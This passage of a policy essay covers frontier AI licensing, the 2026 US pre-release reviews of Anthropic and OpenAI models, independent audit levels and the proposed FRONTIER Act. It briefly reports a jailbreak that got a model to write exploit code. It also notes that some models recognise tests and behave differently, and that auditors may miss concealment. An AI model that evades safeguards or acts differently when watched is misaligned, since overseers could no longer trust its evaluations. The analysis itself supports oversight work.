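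Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that governments should instead make society more resilient, for example by securing the software that attackers target, so that safety doesn't depend on keeping capable models out of the wrong hands.

The evidence since 2023 has mostly supported them on feasibility. Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5's general score, and Epoch AI estimates that it used less compute than the EU's threshold. The best reply is that licensing doesn't have to work forever to be useful. New abilities still tend to appear first at a few rich companies that a regulator can easily find, and a delay there gives defenders time to build resilience, so licensing and resilience can work together. Half of Anthropic's framework is about resilience, according to the company's summary, with measures such as screening orders for synthetic genes and replacing old software in critical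 infrastructure.

Their point about dependence on a few suppliers is harder to assess. Three companies already dominate API sales without licensing, but licensing could make it harder for others to catch up.

### Who pays for permission

Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. In the 2025 fiscal year, for example, the FDA charged about $4.3 million to review a new drug application with clinical data. For the hypothetical companies in the discussion of triggers, such a fee would be less than 0.01% of the rich company's $50 billion revenue but more than a fifth of the low-revenue laboratory's $20 million.

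Published cost estimates for AI come from a different kind of regime. A 2021 study for the European Commission, by Andrea Renda and colleagues, estimated that makers of high-risk applications, such as software for sorting job applicants, would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system under the AI Act, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A frontier developer would need far more expensive tests and security, but paperwork costs on that scale are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

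Waiting could cost a small company much more than any fee. The low-revenue laboratory spends $300 million of its investors' money a year, or $25 million a month, so a two-month review costs it $50 million while it can't release its only new product. The rich company keeps selling its older models during the review. This seems to be the strongest version of the entrenchment objection, because even a free review would hurt the smaller company more.

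Sacks makes a cruder version of the objection. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to pursue "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would serve its own interests. Companies that would be subject to the rules helped write both the 2023 paper and the 2026 draft bill, which is a good reason to read the proposals closely. But the scope of Amodei's proposal doesn't fit the accusation very well. A model would be covered only if it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP and its developer either earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. The rules would apply to the rich company and the in-house company, but not to the low-revenue laboratory or the adapter, the invented company that sells a modified open-weight model.

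Exempting small developers therefore answers most of the objection about cost, though a company would face the whole burden at once when its revenue reached $500 million. The exemption also leaves a gap in safety, since nobody would have to test the low-revenue laboratory's model, which scores nearly as well as the best.

Governments could instead keep the review for small developers but reduce the fees and delays. The FDA can waive the fee for a small company's first application. An AI regulator could do the same, and could review small companies' models first so that they don't wait months. This would be safer than an exemption, but the regulator would need more staff, and even a quick review takes some time.

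Incumbents might also gain influence over the standards, because they have the most experience testing frontier models and the most people to send to meetings. An exemption wouldn't prevent this. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* itself says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. When writing the tests, regulators would need to hear from people outside the leading companies, or the tests may fit those companies' methods.

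### Open-weight models and the four-month gap

A release licence is most demanding for open-weight models. Amodei's agency could block or reverse a release, but nobody can take back published weights, and users can often remove the safeguards with more training. A regulator would therefore have to be much surer before approving a release. It would probably refuse to license open weights for a model with a dangerous ability, so licensing might in practice ban them at the frontier while allowing the same model behind an API.

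A licensing requirement would apply only to developers within the regulator's reach. An American agency could not stop Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K2.5, from publishing a model in China. It might bar American cloud companies from offering the model, but people could still download copies and run them elsewhere. Kimi K2.5 also falls below Amodei's compute threshold, so it wouldn't need a review.

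Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which gives a rough idea of how long a licensing review can be useful. Suppose a closed model is ready on 1 January and an open model would match it on 1 May. A two-month review delays the closed model's release to 1 March. If the open developer works independently, its model still arrives on 1 May, so the closed model's lead falls from four months to two. If the open developer trains on the closed model's outputs, its release might slip to 1 July. Reviewing closed models can therefore delay some open ones, but only to the extent that they rely on closed models' outputs.

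In the independent case, anyone could download a comparable model before a review of more than four months ended. Refusing permission altogether would keep the ability from the public for about four months. That figure describes general ability, and the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. Still, the figure is a reason to prefer short reviews and temporary blocks to permanent refusals.

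Third Way proposes a similar approach, in which any decision to block or release a model would be time-limited and reversible, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. This could work well in cybersecurity, because software companies can fix many serious flaws within a few months if they know about them. Defences against biological attack, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and monitoring for new outbreaks, would probably take much longer to build. Four months would therefore help least in biology, where the first premise is strongest.

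## Pre-release review in the United States in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the US government delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although no American law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. The review the government was setting up at the time was officially voluntary, so the episode is a test of whether a voluntary review can work as a licence.

### What the order asks of developers

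President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't create new duties for companies unless a statute authorizes them. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests of how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, decides which models meet the threshold. The director must first consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

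The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether the order covers a model it is still building. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. It can also work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that its section on the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

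Under the order, only a model's hacking ability triggers review, which avoids the problems of counting training compute. However, a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would escape review, even though the argument for requiring permission in advance is strongest for biology.

The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they may have it before the public does. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls the cut a compromise between the administration's security and anti-regulation factions.

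### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a few partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using either model, as Kahn (2026) reported. The ban applied even inside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned that customers might also have to keep their foreign employees from using such models or any software that automatically sent requests to them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

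According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls ran from 12 to 30 June and access to Fable returned on 1 July. Some sources therefore count 18 days, to the end of the controls, and others 19, to the return of access. Some Mythos users regained access sooner, on 26 June, when the government allowed a group of American organisations to use it again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at over 100 companies and federal agencies.

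Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise and found that every other model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same code. It argued that if the government recalled models over such narrow jailbreaks, no developer could release anything. It still complied, and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statutory process.

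To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. The company also promised to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. These promises are very much like the conditions on a licence. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited them in his letter as the basis for lifting the controls, and that his department reserved the right to reimpose a licensing requirement if Anthropic broke them.

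### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still off, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June, to 20 partners according to Quartz (2026). In a memo quoted by The Information, Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public account, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part, and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

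The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

It is hard to say who made the decision. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official seems right about the law, but OpenAI still waited, as an applicant for a licence has to. It had just seen the Commerce Department shut off the best models of its main rival, Anthropic, and Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. Fear of the same treatment may not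 have been OpenAI's main motive, however, because it had been discussing the release with officials since before the Anthropic order.

### The government's reasons

The security concern was serious. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Since Fable is the same model, only its safeguards kept that ability from the general public, and Anthropic accepts that somebody will probably find a jailbreak that defeats such safeguards broadly. An official who hears of a successful bypass can't know at once whether it is a narrow trick or the start of something worse. A short suspension while experts find out is a defensible response, particularly when the reassuring evidence comes from the company that wants its product back. (Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers, after testing the old and new safeguards,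 agreed that both were extremely strong.)

Axios' source said that the government stepped in on GPT-5.6 because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards. OpenAI's tests support a milder version of this claim, as the model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI said it chose a phased release partly because benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model. After the launch, Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" following a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). His account is weak evidence because he will need officials' goodwill for the next model, but it suggests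 that the review was more than a formality.

It is harder to tell whether the government treated the two companies alike. On 22 June, while Anthropic's models were still suspended, OpenAI released an updated cybersecurity model. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) says this model rivalled Mythos and met much less political resistance. The Amazon report may explain why officials acted against Fable, but it explains the ban on Mythos 5 less well because only trusted partners could use that model. Relations between Anthropic and the government were also already poor. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. None of this proves that the government was retaliating, but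 the government can't easily disprove it without published criteria.

### Ball's argument

Dean Ball, who had argued alongside Ramakrishnan for regulating companies instead of models, had by then left the White House. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in late June with a note that it does not give OpenAI's views, he argues that the order created an involuntary licensing system in practice. Its main fault, he says, is that nobody, including the officials who would grant a licence, knows what a developer must do to get one. He expects them to refuse every request until they have a standard for judging when a model is safe enough. He doubts that they can write a good one soon, because the senior officials involved are mostly new to the subject and the administration fired a new head of CAISI, who had experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of hiring him.

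Ball accepts that the danger is real and blames officials who spent the previous year dismissing it, but he objects to the harm done by unpredictable reviews. Developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. They also improve their safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use a model, which they can't do in a small preview. And if only government-approved organisations can use the best models, those that are already powerful gain most. David Sacks made a related complaint in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), warning that the restrictions departed from the president's own pro-innovation strategy.

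One of Ball's predictions, that the government would keep refusing releases because it had no standard for approving them, proved wrong within two weeks. The government allowed the release of both Fable and GPT-5.6 before it had finished its framework. The delays were also fairly short. If a model earns most of its money in four months, a 13-day delay takes up about a tenth of that time. Ball's main claim has held up better, because the releases followed private negotiations and nobody outside them learned what would have satisfied the government.

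### Process or discretion

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, offers a way to judge such a system without seeing inside it. De Mooy, a policy consultant, thinks that security review before release is reasonable in principle. What matters to her is whether the government runs a governance process, with published thresholds, time limits, clear outcomes and accountability, or simply reserves the discretion to act as it likes. She proposes that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions:

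- What makes a model subject to review?
- How long can the review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
- Who gets early access, and by what criteria?
- What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
- What will the public learn, and when?

De Mooy suggests that the government could publish the kinds of hacking ability that lead to a review and classify the tests themselves. This responds to the argument that published tests would help developers train models to pass them and would show adversaries what the government fears. The precedent is export controls, under which the government for decades published the length of encryption key that required a licence but kept its methods of assessment secret.

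She would let a developer release its model when the review period ends unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This is probably her most useful proposal, because without it officials who are unsure can let the review run on, and the delay hurts the developer.

De Mooy's questions and Anthropic's call for a statute suggest five requirements for a lawful pre-release review, and the government did poorly on all of them. Published criteria let a developer prepare, and deadlines stop a review from becoming an unannounced ban. Written reasons give the developer something to correct or dispute, and an appeal lets someone other than the original decision-maker hear the dispute. A statutory basis means the legislature has approved the power and set its limits.

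| Requirement | Order against Anthropic | GPT-5.6 preview | Framework under the executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | No | No | No; the public knows only that the threshold concerns hacking |
| Deadline | No; lasted 18 days | No; lasted 13 days | Partly; 30 days before partners get access, then no limit |
| Written reasons | Partly; no specifics at first, some when the controls ended | No; general concerns, mostly through unnamed sources | The order does not require them |
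| Appeal | None used; Anthropic negotiated | None | None in the order |
| Statutory basis | Partly; export-control law | No; a request | No; the order disclaims any licensing power |

The export-control order had the strongest legal basis, but export-control law exists to keep technology from foreigners. Using it to take a product away from Americans as well, because a company couldn't verify its users' nationality, stretches the law far beyond that purpose. The GPT-5.6 request was milder and had no legal basis that OpenAI could have challenged. A company that agrees to a request has nothing to appeal, which is a disadvantage of voluntary review for both the company and the public.

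A voluntary review also depends on developers having a reason to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. Anthropic and OpenAI had strong reasons to cooperate because they sell to the government, want to release more models and could face export controls. Moonshot has few of those reasons, yet its Kimi K2.7 could write the exploit code that contributed to Fable's suspension.

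### The framework since August

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished and that companies would discuss it at a meeting the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Outsiders know about its contents only from leaks. Axios, citing three unnamed sources, reported that the framework exempts open models and restricts a developer's own staff from using a new model during the 30-day review, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). If the report about staff use is correct, the review could slow research as well as sales.

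The secrecy affects some developers more than others. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the large companies had read the framework while open-source developers had mostly been left out, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published. The same month, Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and found the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether a review took place. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviews make models safer.

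The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a de facto licensing system. Conner asked which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. A few days earlier, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) had objected that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the models, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. These changes would help with the first of the five requirements and reduce the need for an appeal, but the same agencies would still make the final decision.

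The White House has meanwhile focused publicly on the voluntary accord of 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a move in the opposite direction from the June order, towards what the president calls "self-policing". On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December and set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January. By early December the government did not appear to have published, replaced or withdrawn the review framework.

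## Certification and independent audit

An independent audit should give outsiders more information than the White House's confidential reviews do. The auditor examines confidential material and publishes a conclusion that others can use without seeing the material. How far they can rely on it depends on what the auditor examined.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate can be about a model's behaviour, a company's process or the competence of the assessor.

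| Object | Example | What the public learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's behaviour | In three weeks of tests, this version gave no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | How one version did on certain tests, with certain settings | Other versions, other tools, dangers nobody tested for |
| A company's process | The developer followed its published safety policy last year | Staff did what the company had promised | Whether the promises were good enough |
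| The assessor's competence | A state agency recognises this organisation as qualified to audit AI | The assessor has shown expertise and disclosed its interests | Everything about any particular model |

The first kind is the most familiar because regulators certify radio equipment in much the same way, by testing it against set limits. The third kind is the easiest to misread because a developer could advertise that a state-recognised organisation had audited it, and many readers would assume that the state had approved the model.

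A subtler problem is that a certificate of process can show that a developer followed its policy without showing that its model is safe. Suppose the policy requires staff to test each new model's hacking ability and send the results to the chief executive before release. If they do, an auditor will find full compliance, even if the results were alarming and the chief executive released the model anyway. To conclude that the model is safe, the auditor would also have to know that the policy covers the right dangers, that it stops a release at the right point and that its safeguards work. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares this to marking an essay. A teacher can see at a glance whether the student answered the question, but needs much longer to judge whether the argument is sound.

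Compliance audits may reward weak policies, since a company that promises little can easily keep its promises. They are still worth having, because a published policy means very little if outsiders can't tell whether staff follow it.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is the most detailed plan for such audits. Its lead author is Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and its contributors include Ball and Ramakrishnan. The paper sorts audits into four levels by how much confidence they justify.

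| Level | Time and access | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Ready when (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | Now |
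| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; compute and incident records; staff interviews | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Problems in systems they didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models, training data and safety-related messages; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
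| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new ways of cheating | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The paper describes the first level as the peak of current practice. In one of the earliest examples, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It concedes that some other fields wouldn't call a first-level engagement an audit.

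A law that required audits today would mostly produce audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The dates for the higher levels depend on investment, and I would treat them with some caution because several contributors work for organisations that already assess AI systems.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. The paper's very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit, $1 million or more for a second-level audit, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. The hypothetical low-revenue laboratory, which spends $300 million a year, would pay at most 0.2% of that for a first-level audit. A two-month licensing review would cost it $50 million in lost time.

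The paper recommends that auditors examine the whole company, for reasons similar to Ball and Ramakrishnan's. An auditor might correctly report that the flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier model that only staff use. A company might also secure its API well but its weights poorly, so a thief could steal the weights and run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. The paper says that at least two frontier companies have already had AI research stolen.

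### Can anyone measure safety?

A certificate of behaviour is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Saturated benchmarks, on which models get nearly everything right, are a particular problem. A low score on a hacking test is some evidence that a model can't do much damage, but a near-perfect score doesn't show how far the model's ability exceeds what the test can measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that some tests don't measure what they are supposed to, and that attempts to provoke bad behaviour depend heavily on the testers' skill.

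Even a perfect result is weaker than it looks. If a model fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result can't comfortably rule out:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. At a million similar requests a day, that would be 3,000 daily failures. Attackers would cause failures at a higher rate because they don't send typical requests. They keep trying until something works and then reuse it.

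The system can also change after the test. The developer might leave the weights unchanged but connect a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. The paper calls this configuration drift and warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that audit findings state their assumptions and expire when one stops being true, with automatic monitoring to detect this. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

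Safety can be measured well enough to support narrow claims about known dangers as of a particular date, but not a general certificate that a model is safe. Auditing a company's process avoids part of this problem but proves less, because an auditor can confirm that staff ran a test without knowing whether the test was any good.

### California regulates the auditors

Illinois will require audits from 2028, whereas California has decided who may carry them out. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 and issued an executive order nine days later, according to Mondaq.

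AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from January 2029 nobody in California may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without being on it. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a test that a developer commissions out of interest may not be covered. Registered auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work or assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for its subject at the same company in the previous 12 months. Each report must cover whether the company followed its internal safety standards, what the auditor couldn't establish, and how to fix any deficiencies. The penalties are removal from the register and referral to the attorney general or another enforcement body.

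SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of independent verification organisations. To join, an auditor must show a state agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing ways to measure them. It must then report every year on its methods and any funding that could affect its independence. Both laws certify auditors, but neither requires developers to hire them.

The main incentive to get an audit under SB 813 is legal. If somebody sues a company over harm caused by a model, the fact that it had an audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Nobody yet knows how much weight courts will give this. An audit could also hurt the company's defense if it found a flaw that the company then ignored, so a developer that expects an audit to find problems might prefer not to have one.

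Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 brings some deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. For the register of auditors, Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also called for expert recommendations by 16 November 2026 on much stronger measures, including verification organisations stationed inside frontier companies and a government-verified shutdown mechanism. Those measures would begin to resemble the continuous access in the paper's third level.

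### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, H.R. 9925, would regulate auditors and require developers to use them. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from Obernolte and Trahan's broader June draft. The bill's duties build up over three tiers, and its financial tests cover three years.

| Tier | Test | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
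| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; have an annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Retain a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment |

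*Congress moves at tech pace* puts roughly five companies in the top tier. The hypothetical in-house company, which earns $2 billion a year and spends $3 billion, would just miss it. Over three years, its $6 billion in revenue would pass the revenue test, but its $9 billion in spending would fall short of the spending test. King, who supports the bill, objects that it would also miss a research company that spends far more than $10 billion before it has any revenue. He would put a company in the top tier if it passed either test, which would include both companies.

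In the middle tier's annual audit, the auditor checks only whether the developer "substantially complied" with its own framework, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the framework's contents. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

The bill's top tier addresses the harder question of whether the framework is adequate. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license verification organisations after reviewing their methods, staff and independence from the AI industry. A very large developer would choose one and give it unredacted access to records, systems and people. The organisation would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain what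 it will do about any recommendations, and the organisation would have another seven to say whether it thinks that is enough. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the recommendations, though Commerce's regulations might make some corrections compulsory.

The standard itself is strange because it treats risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Taken literally, it would pass a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage if the model's expected benefits exceeded $100 billion. An auditor would have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and nobody knows how to estimate either well. Under Amodei's proposal, testers would assess only severe risks, which avoids this problem.

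The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a specified kind of incident such as an autonomous cyberattack. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could carry up to ten years in prison.

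These powers compare well with how Fable 5 was suspended. The government would have to work from a statutory definition, meet deadlines, give reasons and defend its decision at a hearing if the developer asked for one. These powers would also be the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, although officials could still claim to be acting for another reason. The appeal process is the weak point because, except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. An 18-day suspension like Fable's could therefore end before a judge saw it.

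All of this would depend on a small new office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, lists the office's many jobs, from writing the licensing rules to reviewing every incident report. Three sets of regulations would be due within 180 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's testing body, to support such a system, but the July bill dropped that authorisation.

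### State law and the new Congress

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The sponsors' July summary lists the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets. The bill would presumably override Illinois's audit requirement. AB 1405 might survive because it imposes duties on auditors rather than developers.

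The sponsors have since changed course. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released a new summary of the bill, which would make federal law a minimum and leave more protective state laws in force. The text of the revised bill had not appeared by the end of November.

The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and lists no further action as of early September. Later that month, no AI bill had yet reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

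They would do so under a Democratic majority, which helps Trahan and makes the original ban on state rules very unlikely. Broadband Breakfast reports that Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, rejects federal standards that bar stricter state rules and is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. The president's signature would be harder to get. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

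The White House's position is unclear. In February it said it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah bill with similar transparency duties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), but this may reflect its dislike of state laws in particular. It also opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI, and the FRONTIER Act would create an official with rulemaking powers. But the president's September accord relies on external auditors. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain. I think compulsory audits would be among the easier things to agree on, provided the two sides can settle what happens to state law.

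### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft under a long-standing arrangement in which selected employees of the manufacturer check compliance on the agency's behalf.

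The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (September 2020) that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the session, but none of them told the agency. Boeing later let MCAS move the aircraft's stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and important FAA officials didn't learn of the change. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA reported feeling potential undue pressure.

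The people responsible for reporting problems to the regulator worked for the company that those reports could harm. The regulator also relied on an assessment of an earlier, weaker version of the aircraft's system, an example of configuration drift.

The FRONTIER Act's top tier guards against both. The verification organisation doesn't belong to the developer, and the developer can't edit a report before the Under Secretary receives it. If new information or a change to the model undermines an earlier favourable finding, the organisation must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment after an incident. The middle tier has weaker safeguards, because the auditor sends its report first to the developer, which then has 30 days to pass on a copy. California's 12-month rule would keep a company's recent managers off the audit team.

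None of these rules gives the regulator more expertise. The FAA relied on Boeing partly because Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft best, and an Under Secretary with too few staff might rely on verification organisations in the same way.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that one agency, Moody's, had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A, its top grade, between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it rated triple-A in 2006. The commission blamed flawed computer models, thin resources, a lack of meaningful public oversight, the drive for market share and pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings. Moody's revenue from such complex products had grown from $199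 million in 2000 to $887 million, or 44% of its total revenue, in 2006.

A bank that wanted a good rating chose and paid the rating agency, and could switch to another. This could lower standards even if nobody falsified anything, because an agency could notice which methods kept its customers and favor those.

This is awkward for the FRONTIER Act, whose supporters count competition among its strengths. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. King argues that no developer will want a verifier known for being slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but developers may not want a strict one either. Only about five companies are in the top tier, so a verification organisation that lost one customer could lose a large part of its income.

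The bill's main protection is that the Under Secretary must revoke an organisation's licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards. The exception is when the organisation had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, which gives organisations a good reason to document problems. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient organisation might go unpunished for years, just as generous mortgage ratings looked sound while house prices were rising. Revoking a licence would also be disruptive if only two or three organisations were available. The bill also largely shields licensed organisations from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

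California requires disclosure of funding and bars interests that would impair an auditor's objectivity, but the company still picks the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes furthest, proposing standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor and, from its third level upward, payment by someone other than the developer. No current scheme does this. Commerce could assign verification organisations to developers and pay them from an industry levy, and the bill already charges large developers a fee to cover registration costs. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a similar system for credit ratings. The commission completed the study but never adopted the system, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

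## How bank regulation compares

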